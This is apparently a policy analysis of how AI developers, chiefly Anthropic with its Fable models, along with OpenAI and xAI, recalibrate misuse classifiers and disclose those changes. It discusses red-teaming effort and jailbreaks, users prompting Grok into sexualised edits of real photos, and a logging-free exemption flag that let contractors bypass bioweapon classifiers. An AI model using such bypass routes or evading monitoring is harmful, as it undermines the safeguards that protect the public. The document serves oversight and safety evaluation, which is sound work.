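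The amount of work an attack takes is a more useful measure. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found some way around every system it tested. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on earlier classifiers, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight chemical-weapons questions, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four spent an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. If equally skilled people needed only 15 hours after a change, protection would be weaker, whatever the average miss rate was.

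Old red-teaming results don't carry over to a looser classifier. Anthropic warned that its deployed system might be less robust than the one in the challenge, because the deployed classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. Companies usually loosen a classifier to reduce false positives, so they need to red-team it again afterwards.

### From hours of effort to risk

Even a reliable estimate of the extra hours doesn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To argue that it is, developers can write a safety case, a term from older safety-critical industries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, quotes a UK defence standard that defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it can't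 do the dangerous thing. Once it can, the argument has to rest on safeguards, so changing a classifier also changes the argument.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the evaluation into five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or check it. Regular reassessment is included because safeguards that were adequate at launch can become inadequate as new jailbreaks appear.

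*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate risk from red-teaming results. Red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each person gets and how long it takes. The developer then adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans. The result is E(r), the time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards.

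The expected harm per year is then

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage if one succeeds, f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. Safeguards change p(t) by making attackers slower. If an attacker would make Q requests a day with an unguarded model, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

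Attackers take longer to reach the same chance of success, and some give up first. Subtracting the harm that would happen with no AI assistant gives the harm the assistant adds.

In this invented example, 20 people a year make an attempt. Each needs 200 answers, at 10 a day, for a 10% chance of success.

| Safeguard | Days spent evading it | Total days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
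|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Old classifier | 40 | 60 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Looser classifier | 15 | 35 | 30% | 0.6 |

If these people would succeed 0.05 times a year without AI, the assistant adds 0.15 successes with the old classifier and 0.55 with the looser one. A company that had set its limit at 0.3 could not release the looser classifier. The AI Security Institute, whose staff helped write the paper, argues in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that limits on measured safeguard performance would make such decisions transparent.

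The method's weakness is that nobody knows most of the numbers it needs. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose assumptions that err on the side of caution. Anthropic declined to set a numerical target in its 2025 report, arguing that the risk of AI-assisted weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It required only that its safeguards put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm.

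The objection is much stronger against an absolute estimate of risk than against a comparison. The number of attempts and the damage from each are the hardest to estimate, and both cancel when a company divides the risk after a change by the risk before it. In the example, the looser classifier triples the expected successes whether attackers make two attempts a year or 20. The company still has to estimate how quickly attackers give up, but it can try several assumptions and see whether the answer changes.

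### When a change breaks the argument

A safety case depends on particular claims, so one can check which of them a recalibration affects. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the ones real attackers will face. Their hypothetical developer patches weaknesses slightly more often during testing than in deployment, and an expert has to argue that even this small difference doesn't matter. If the developer loosens the classifier after the test, that requirement is no longer met, and the old red-teaming results don't support the safety of the new system.

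The case also depends on the claim that the developer will maintain or improve the safeguards. As evidence, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's procedures and say that outsiders seem unlikely to remove the safeguards. A more likely threat is that the developer will weaken them under pressure from its customers, and only the developer's own procedures protect against that.

Clymer and colleagues give the developer a month to correct a deployment when its risk is on course to exceed the limit. In their simulation of a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attackers need time to exploit the jailbreak. A month would be too long if an attack took only days. A planned loosening doesn't seem to warrant any grace period, since the company chooses the date and can test the change beforehand.

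Anthropic's 2025 report had a similar trigger. If the company learned of a change that "could materially affect the strength of the arguments", the executive responsible for its safety policy had to investigate and act within 30 days. The report also predicted that effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available no more than one day in every five to ten, and a later change could be checked against that prediction. If a new classifier raised the figure to one day in two, the argument would need rewriting.

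### A test for a material change

These measurements suggest a practical test. The company compares the new system with the last one it fully assessed, and treats the change as material if any of the following is true:

- On the same dangerous prompts, the new system misses more than the old one by a margin that the company fixed in advance, either overall or in any topic, language or attack type.
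- The company has tested too few prompts to rule out a loss of that size.
- Skilled testers need clearly less time to get past the safeguards.
- The company now permits a kind of request that it used to block, or has substantially widened an exemption.
- Users get noticeably different treatment, such as many more or many fewer refusals in their field.

The second condition puts the burden of proof on the company. If the new classifier catches all of 100 prompts that the old one caught, then by the 3/n rule, it could still miss up to 3% of such prompts. A company with a margin of one percentage point would need about 300 prompts. The margin should also depend on the old classifier's miss rate, since one extra percentage point means a fifth more misses if that rate was 5%, and twice as many if it was 1%.

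New permissions count as material regardless of test results, because a classifier that follows looser rules perfectly will score perfectly on prompts labelled under those rules. The last condition doesn't depend on danger, so it makes an 85% fall in biology fallbacks material even if the new classifier misses nothing new, and it also covers tightening. When Anthropic tested a quick retraining against recent jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of hard biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, which biologists would want to know.

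### Many small changes

Ten changes that each add half a percentage point to the miss rate would all pass a test with a one-point limit. Together they would raise the miss rate from 5% to 10%, doubling the number of dangerous requests that get through. The company might not notice any one of these increases, because in a paired test with 600 prompts, half a point is a net increase of three missed prompts, and chance alone can easily produce a difference of four.

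The company therefore has to keep the last fully assessed classifier, compare each new version with it rather than with last week's version, and track the total loss of protection. It can reset that total only after another full assessment with new red-teaming. Anthropic reported that it could build a retrained classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, so the automated part is practical. Finding a universal jailbreak by hand took its testers about 50 hours, which makes human red-teaming after every adjustment unrealistic, but a company could require it whenever the total loss reaches the margin.

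Test prompts also become less reliable with reuse. Engineers who see the results of each version will keep the versions that do well on those prompts, and after enough rounds the score will overstate the classifier's performance. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points, picked the best on one set of data, and measured it on another. A company that frequently recalibrates its classifier needs a separate set of dangerous prompts that the engineers tuning it never see.

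Protection can also weaken when the company changes nothing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that monitoring signals are increasingly hard to keep up to date as models and users change together. Rerunning an old test set won't reveal this, because its prompts haven't changed. Clymer and colleagues propose that red-teamers keep attacking the system for as long as it is deployed, and search the internet and black markets for new methods as real attackers would.

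### A stronger model behind the same classifier

Protection can also weaken when a company puts a more capable model behind an unchanged classifier. The miss rate may stay the same, but each miss gives an attacker better help. In the worked example, suppose the new model raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 20%. With the old, stricter classifier, expected successes rise from 0.2 to 0.4 a year, and the assistant's share rises from 0.15 to 0.35, above the limit of 0.3.

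The classifier may also perform worse. A classifier that screens the model's answers will be applied to text in a new style, and a probe has to be retrained for the new model. Upgrading the fallback model also gives attackers better help, though on a smaller scale.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic required a review before deploying a model with significantly different capabilities. That requirement doesn't cover a series of modest upgrades, none of them significant alone. GovAI recommends that developers specify how safeguards must get stronger as a model's ability to help with biological weapons grows, even within one capability tier. Under that rule, an unchanged classifier would need a new justification each time the model it guards improved.

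## What companies disclosed about recent safeguard changes

Anthropic announced three changes to Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the two months after launch, and a fourth with Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The announcements differ a good deal in their content and in how much evidence Anthropic provided.

### The hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic described Fable 5's new safeguards in two documents on 9 June. In the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it promised to tell users whenever its cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation classifiers triggered a fallback. Another safeguard, which weakened answers about building frontier AI models without telling users, appeared only in the system card. The promise was accurate for the three areas it covered, and Anthropic referred readers to the card for its other safeguards. But a customer who read only the post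 would have concluded that Anthropic always told users when a safeguard limited Fable 5's answers.

Critics found the paragraph within hours, but they objected to different things. Lambert objected to losing access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected to the restriction itself, which he thought would hold back people building AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, worried about the reputation of AI safety. According to Goldman, he wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models at length, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from developing frontier models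 with Fable 5, but had made a serious mistake in hiding the restriction.

Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. On 10 June it told reporters that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, and that programmers calling the model from their own software would get a reason for each refusal. In a second post, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought dropping the whole category of refusals would have been much better.

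He also quoted Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". A user who sees a fallback knows that one wording has failed and can try others until one works. To withstand this, the classifier has to catch requests that fall somewhat short of what Anthropic wants to stop, so it also catches more harmless ones. Users aren't told when a hidden safeguard makes their answers worse, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release it sooner, with what it called "very few false positives". Making the safeguard visible meant blocking more requests, and a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

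The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic published no false-positive rate for either version. It would also have struggled to learn about the hidden safeguard's mistakes, because users can't report wrong decisions they don't know about. The secrecy was incomplete, since the system card named both the topics and the methods, and a rival lab could have compared Fable 5's answers on those topics with another model's. Users who had never read the card were the most likely to be misled.

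Anthropic corrected some of its documents but not others. On 11 June it revised its *System Card* (2026) and noted in a dated changelog that an earlier version had described a different safeguard. It listed the passages it had changed but did not keep the old description. The section no longer describes the hidden methods or estimates how much traffic they would affect. It also gives no estimate for the new safeguard, which probably affects more traffic. Anyone who wants the original wording has to find a copy such as Willison's. The launch post still listed only three areas after Anthropic updated it on 12 June to announce that it was suspending the model.

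In the card, Anthropic explained the restriction by writing that it feared speeding up developers whose systems pose similar risks but may lack matching safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. It added that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. After the backlash, it also cited national security. A spokesperson quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, said that the US and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards stop Claude from eroding that lead. The rewritten section of the card does not include this reason.

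These reasons support different restrictions. A safeguard meant to protect an American lead in chips could exempt American labs, but one meant to slow AI development everywhere could not. One meant to enforce the terms of service would cover competitors, even careful ones. Readers can't tell which reason determined what the classifier blocks, and this matters because the company gains commercially from the restriction.

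### A tighter cybersecurity classifier

Anthropic announced its next change on 30 June, the day the US government lifted export controls on Fable 5. The company had trained a new cybersecurity classifier to stop the technique that Amazon reported.

Anthropic reported blocking over 99% of cases, but didn't say how many attempts that figure was based on or how many extra false positives to expect. Programmers therefore couldn't tell whether they would face one more interruption a month or several a day. The figure covers a single known technique, which is the easiest kind of attack to train a classifier against, so it shows that Anthropic fixed the reported problem but gives little evidence about other attacks.

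By Anthropic's account, the problem was minor. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. It concluded that the technique reached only into the safety margin and exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. Soon afterwards, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that scores zero for added capability gets a zero overall. The technique that led Anthropic to tighten its safeguards would probably have rated at or near 0.

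It is therefore not obvious why Anthropic accepted more false positives to block it. The timeline suggests that Anthropic wanted the government to lift the controls, and the company said it had worked closely with the government on the new classifier. But it never said whether the new classifier was a condition for lifting them. If it was, users faced more false positives for the sake of a political settlement as well as safety, and Anthropic's stated reason was incomplete.

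In the published verdict on its tests, the government gave the old and new safeguards the same praise, so the verdict doesn't show how much added protection came with the extra false positives. The detailed results might show this.

Anthropic also promised to notify the government when it finds significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised the government early access to both the model and its safeguards. These promises would cover most emergency changes that tighten safeguards and most major launches, but they wouldn't clearly cover loosening a classifier between launches, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier five weeks later.

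Together with the draft scale, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to do, which is the most useful disclosure in the whole sequence for an outsider trying to judge later changes. It sorts requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as ransomware and other malware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits, which they should block until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking.
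- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging and installing security patches, which the classifiers are not intended to block.

Users can use this list to tell mistaken refusals from intended ones. If Fable 5 refuses to debug a harmless program, the classifier has made an error by Anthropic's own standard, but if it refuses to run a penetration test, the classifier is working as Anthropic intended. Anthropic warned that the classifiers might change in response to feedback. It didn't give error rates for the four groups, which would have shown how closely the classifiers follow the list.

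### A looser biology classifier

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had rewritten its biology rules and retrained the classifier. It said users would see far fewer fallbacks when they asked about lab results, symptoms or school biology, and doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

Anthropic gave fuller reasons for this change than for any of the others. It explained that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. It also explained why dangerous research is hard to separate from legitimate research. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.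 Readers could see what Anthropic had considered, even if they disagreed with its decision.

The evidence was much more limited. Anthropic first wrote that the update had "reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across our product surfaces". In its 1 September announcement of Fable 5.1, it wrote that the classifier fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These claims differ because the first covers all biology-related fallbacks. Suppose that 1,000 biology requests fell back each day at launch, 700 of them elementary questions and 300 research questions. If only elementary fallbacks fell by 85%, 405 fallbacks would remain, a total drop of about 60%. If all fallbacks fell by 85%, only 150 would remain, so at least 150 of the research questions would no longer fall back.

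The gap shrinks if few of the original fallbacks were research questions. For example, if 950 were elementary questions and 50 were research questions, an 85% fall in the elementary ones alone would cut the total by 81%, and both of Anthropic's statements could be roughly right. The actual mix may well be similar, since many more people ask about symptoms than about viral design. But readers would need to know the mix to rule out a large change in what the classifier allows researchers to ask.

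Anthropic said only that it had verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on dangerous requests. The body of the post includes no miss rates for the old or new classifier and no red-teaming results, and it doesn't mention any review of the live requests that the new version began to allow. Anthropic consulted experts about the rules but didn't name them or report their objections, and commenting on rules is different from trying to get past the finished classifier.

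Anthropic had compared miss rates before, when its 2025 report on weapons safeguards disclosed the share of known attacks that a classifier and its replacement each blocked. Readers could have judged the risk much better from the same two numbers for August, even without the prompts behind them, than from the fall in fallbacks. Anthropic has also sometimes disclosed embarrassing figures about its biology safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company's August Risk Report revealed that bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million contractor exchanges.

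Anthropic also did not say in the August post whether the smaller safety margin had weakened protection against jailbreaks. The post's diagram shows the classifier's boundary much closer to dual-use requests. Anthropic said it moved the boundary because the classifier had become better at telling dual-use requests from benign ones, but it reported no test of whether this improvement made up for the smaller margin.

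This matters because Anthropic's published risk assessment relied on these safeguards. In the June system card, Anthropic judged that the underlying model fell short of its capability threshold for helping to develop novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It listed the new biology classifiers among the measures that reduced the remaining risk. The argument probably still holds after the August change, because it depended on restricting research biology and Anthropic kept those restrictions, though how well it holds depends on what "generally" means.

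The public reaction to the biology change was mild. The Next Web reported that Fable 5's refusals had become a running joke, and quoted someone who said it "still refuses to answer how babies are made". It quoted nobody who worried that the new classifier might miss more. In June, a safeguard that affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic had caused an outcry and been reversed within two days. Those hidden limits were a worse surprise for users, but the biology change mattered more for catastrophic risk, so the amount of protest is a poor guide to which changes need the most evidence.

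### Fable 5.1 and the word "false positive"

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it opened vulnerability searches to everyone, but only for source code. It still redirected penetration testing and the scanning of compiled programs.

Anthropic's July list of high-risk uses it meant to block included finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. In its September announcement, the company described vulnerability finding in general as defensive work and allowed it, but didn't say whether the hardest vulnerabilities were still an exception. Someone who read only the announcement would see that a popular restriction was gone but wouldn't know to ask about the exception.

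Anthropic again described its main figure in two ways. Near the top of the announcement, it reported a 60% fall in false positives. Further down, it reported about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of its programming tool, Claude Code. Interventions include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. The comparison was with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which could mean those at launch or the stricter ones of 30 June. If it meant the stricter ones, part of the improvement only reversed that tightening.

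In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had widened the safety margin because the new model was more capable at cyberattacks, and that there were fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. A better classifier could achieve both. But Anthropic defined false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", and it intentionally blocks harmless requests in the safety margin. In August it had counted such requests as false positives. If they no longer count, a company could lower its false-positive rate just by widening the margin, even if its users noticed no improvement or got more refusals. Interventions per session is a better figure for users because it doesn't depend on what the company intended to block.

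Anthropic commissioned more outside testing for this loosening than it reported for the one in August. Two organisations tested the cybersecurity safeguards, the security firm Gray Swan ran automated tests, and Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. That is reassuring about the worst case, but it does not rule out jailbreaks one level down on Anthropic's draft scale, which the company rates as high severity.

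### OpenAI and xAI

Other companies have announced changes with less documentation. On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health. He said it had now mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. From December it would also allow erotica for verified adults. Altman gave early notice and a clear reason, but no evidence that OpenAI had mitigated the problems. The next day, after widespread criticism, he added that ChatGPT would still treat users in a mental health crisis differently from others.

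On 27 October, OpenAI published some evidence in the form of test results for an updated model, which it had developed with help from clinicians. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's answers met OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI gave a before-and-after figure for the dangerous cases, which Anthropic did not do for biology in August. But OpenAI had just improved how the model handled such conversations, and the tests couldn't show how users would fare once it relaxed the other restrictions. On 28 October, Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, argued in *The New York Times* that the public deserved proof rather than the company's word. In December, OpenAI postponed the adult content to 2026.

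xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tightened its safeguards under much heavier pressure. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women and children into sexualised images. On 9 January Grok began telling users on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. This changed who could make such images without changing what the system would refuse to make, and people could still use the tool free of charge in Grok's separate app. The British prime minister's office complained that xAI had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

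On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. It published no test results. Reuters reporters then tried Grok and found that it still produced sexualised images of real people in many cases, even when they told it that the subjects had not agreed. Outsiders could check this safeguard with ordinary requests and judge the results by eye. They can't easily do the same for a bioweapons classifier, because few people can tell a dangerous answer from a useless one and publishing a successful test would be risky.

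A company can also change a safeguard by accident. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a post on a blog about OpenAI's programming tool Codex, describes months of complaints from developers about Codex's cyber-risk classifier interrupting their sessions. The problem got worse on 9 July 2026, when a new version included a faulty change to the prompting of Codex's safety system, Guardian. Guardian began treating ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as attempts to steal data. OpenAI withdrew the change within four days. This account comes from a single blogger.

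### The changes compared

| Change | Direction | Notice given | Reason given | Evidence published | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI relaxes ChatGPT, October 2025 | Looser | Chief executive's post on X, weeks ahead | Serious mental health problems mitigated | None at first; test results 13 days later | Clinicians helped with the updated model |
| xAI limits Grok's images, January 2026 | Tighter | Messages from Grok, then a post on X | Preventing abuse | None | Reuters found that it often failed |
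| Anthropic makes its limits on AI development visible, June 2026 | Probably wider blocking | Statements to reporters and on X, then a changelog entry | Hiding them was the wrong tradeoff | No error rates | None reported |
| Anthropic replaces its cybersecurity classifier, June 2026 | Tighter | Post the day before access returned | A reported bypass | Over 99% of one technique blocked; no false-positive rate | US government tested the old and new versions |
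| OpenAI's Codex blocks ordinary uploads, July 2026 | Tighter, by mistake | None reported; users noticed the blocks | Faulty change to prompting | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic retrains its biology classifier, August 2026 | Looser | Post on the day | Too many harmless questions blocked | About 85% fewer fallbacks; no miss rate | Outside experts commented on the rules; no outside test reported |
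| Anthropic updates cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Looser, though with a wider safety margin | Launch post and system card | Fewer interruptions to defensive work | About 60% fewer interventions; no critical jailbreak found | Two organisations and Gray Swan tested it |

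## What the companies' own safety frameworks require

A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities an AI company tests its models for, what protections it will add once a model has them, and who decides. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI followed with their own. These documents mostly cover what a company must do before it releases a model, and they say much less about what it must tell the public when it adjusts a classifier afterwards.

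### Changing the framework and changing a safeguard

A company can recalibrate a classifier without changing its framework, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1. It can also rewrite the commitments in its framework without changing what its classifiers block.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, sets a strict procedure for changing its own text but has no comparable procedure for changing a classifier. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose any new wording. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and list the differences.

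Outsiders can follow changes in the policy's wording closely because Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists each version with its date, often with a marked-up comparison. Version 3.4 was the ninth version, and the fifth since February 2026.

A company can loosen the wording of its policy while tightening its safeguards, so following only the policy can give the wrong impression of them. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, dated 26 May 2026, raised the capability threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Constantin reports that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Two weeks later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and judged that the underlying model fell short of the new threshold. The model might well have met the old one, since Anthropic wrote in August that its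 models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift. Yet Fable 5 launched with much broader biology blocks than any earlier Claude model.

A company can also change its own obligations by deciding that it has reached a capability threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The decision didn't change any classifier, but the policy ties extra work to that threshold. For example, Anthropic plans to improve its internal red-teaming until its staff are better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined.

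### What Anthropic promises about its classifiers

Anthropic's main promise about classifiers, in a table of planned protections, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic will keep "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with access controls for exempt users, red-teaming and bug bounties. It says the details may change, but that it will maintain "equally or more robust measures over time" and publish updates in its Risk Reports.

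The first phrase sets a fixed floor at the level of Anthropic's original classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues' tests suggest that Anthropic's protection has improved since then. If the floor is all Anthropic promised, it could undo that whole improvement without breaking its promise. The second phrase suggests a stricter rule, under which each version must be at least as good as the last. The policy doesn't specify which reading is right or define "robust", which could refer to the share of known attacks blocked or to the time skilled testers need to get past the safeguards.

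A footnote weakens the promise further by describing that column of the table as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, not separate or additional plans. Under the closest commitment elsewhere in the policy, which is softer, Anthropic will either keep to a Risk Report's description of a protection or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. Read this way, the policy lets Anthropic weaken a classifier if it reports the change and has tried to keep the added risk small.

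The policy also has no category for cyberattacks. Its four categories are known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Of Anthropic's recent changes to the Fable models, only the August biology change clearly falls under the policy. Under these rules, the company could have tightened its cybersecurity classifier in June and loosened it in September without having to report either change.

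In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the main categories. Anthropic's own proposals for legislation support his view. Its June 2026 framework for binding rules on AI developers lists offensive cyber operations as one of four risks that the law should cover (Anthropic, 2026).

### How long a loosening can go unreported

The deadline for telling the public depends heavily on what Anthropic has changed.

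| What happens | What the policy requires | When the public must hear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rewrites the policy | Board approval, publication and a list of changes | By the day the new version takes effect |
| Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model's risks | At release |
| Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | An analysis of that model's risks | Within 30 days |
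| Anthropic makes a noteworthy change to a safeguard | An account of the change and its effect on overall risk | In the next Risk Report, up to about seven months later |
| Anthropic makes a change to a safeguard that it does not consider noteworthy | No report | Never |

The public could wait up to seven months to learn that Anthropic has loosened a classifier. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic loosens a classifier the day after a coverage date, it can leave the change out of that report, and the next report may be published six months after this one.

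The August biology change fell into this window. Anthropic announced the looser classifier on 7 August, after the August Risk Report's coverage date of 15 July but before its publication on 14 August. The policy therefore did not require the report to mention the change, even though it had been in effect for a week when the report came out. The next report is due by 14 February 2027, 191 days after the change. Nobody had to wait for that report to learn of the change, because Anthropic voluntarily announced it the day it was made.

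Anthropic introduced the coverage date in version 3.4, which took effect one week before 15 July. Under the previous wording, the August report would probably have had to cover the biology change. Anthropic explained that it wanted its reports to be thorough without staff having to add very recent events at short notice, which is a fair reason for a 186-page document. But safeguards change faster than such documents, and Mowshowitz thought that even a month's lag, which would have seemed fine a year earlier, was now "quite a while".

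Anthropic must publish an analysis outside the regular cycle only in the two cases in the table that concern new models. Switching off the biology classifier on an existing model would break the promise to keep classifiers running but would not require such an analysis.

The policy requires Anthropic to report noteworthy deviations, even temporary ones, and explain what they meant for the overall level of risk, so Anthropic must justify a change as well as disclose it. Its August post on biology would not have met this requirement, because it gave no estimate of what the new classifier misses. The requirement's weakness is that Anthropic decides which deviations are noteworthy. A company that focuses mainly on how often its safeguards block harmless requests could sincerely regard loosening them as an improvement too minor to report.

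Anthropic may also remove material from the public version, for example to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping attackers. Since version 3.4, it must mark each removal and try to give a brief reason, and it must send the full text to at least 200 employees. A reader might therefore learn that a passage about a classifier is missing but not whether the classifier became stricter or looser. In August, the company removed its whole account of one incident. Anthropic had asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the draft, and according to Constantin, the model rated the incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Outside reviewers would see nearly everything, but Anthropic has to appoint them only in certain cases.

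### Eleven months without classifiers

The August report also provided the first serious test of the duty to report deviations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August disclosed that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on its human feedback platforms, where paid contractors rate and talk to models to produce training data. The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, and lasted until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

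The gap was unintentional. Constantin traces it to a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. Traffic with this flag skipped the blocking classifiers, and the flag also switched off logging, so the tools that might have detected the problem never received the data. Anthropic could find the conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts.

This differed greatly from what Anthropic had told the public. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), published while the gap was still open, listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the company's protections. In practice, 50,000 contractors had such an exemption, and outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic later wrote that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. It thought someone seeking a weapon could probably have been hired, for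 example as a red-teamer.

In version 2.2 of the policy, from the same month the gap opened, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered. It reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people reaching unguarded models, which was "more likely to occur through a universal jailbreak than via model theft". The contractors needed neither a jailbreak nor a stolen model. Mowshowitz remarks that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had literally gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

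After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during those eleven months for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

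That conclusion is plausible, but the review was weakest on the threat that most worried Anthropic, an attacker who had taken a job as a red-teamer. Such an attacker's transcripts would have looked like red-teaming, and staff read only 30 transcripts of that kind. They found nothing concerning in those 30, but by the 3/n rule, up to about a tenth of the red-teaming transcripts could still be concerning. The result also depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

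Anthropic then corrected its February assessment, which had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It now rates the risk at that time as low. It acknowledged that in February it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), called the correction a "quiet retroactive downgrade", though Anthropic made it in a public document.

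A company can't report a change it hasn't noticed, so a stricter duty to disclose would not have helped with the February error. Anthropic could have described its safeguards in good faith that month and still been wrong about 50,000 people. It needed a routine check that its classifiers were running on every route into its models. For instance, sending a few known dangerous prompts through a contractor account each day, and raising an alarm if nothing blocked them, would have revealed the gap almost at once.

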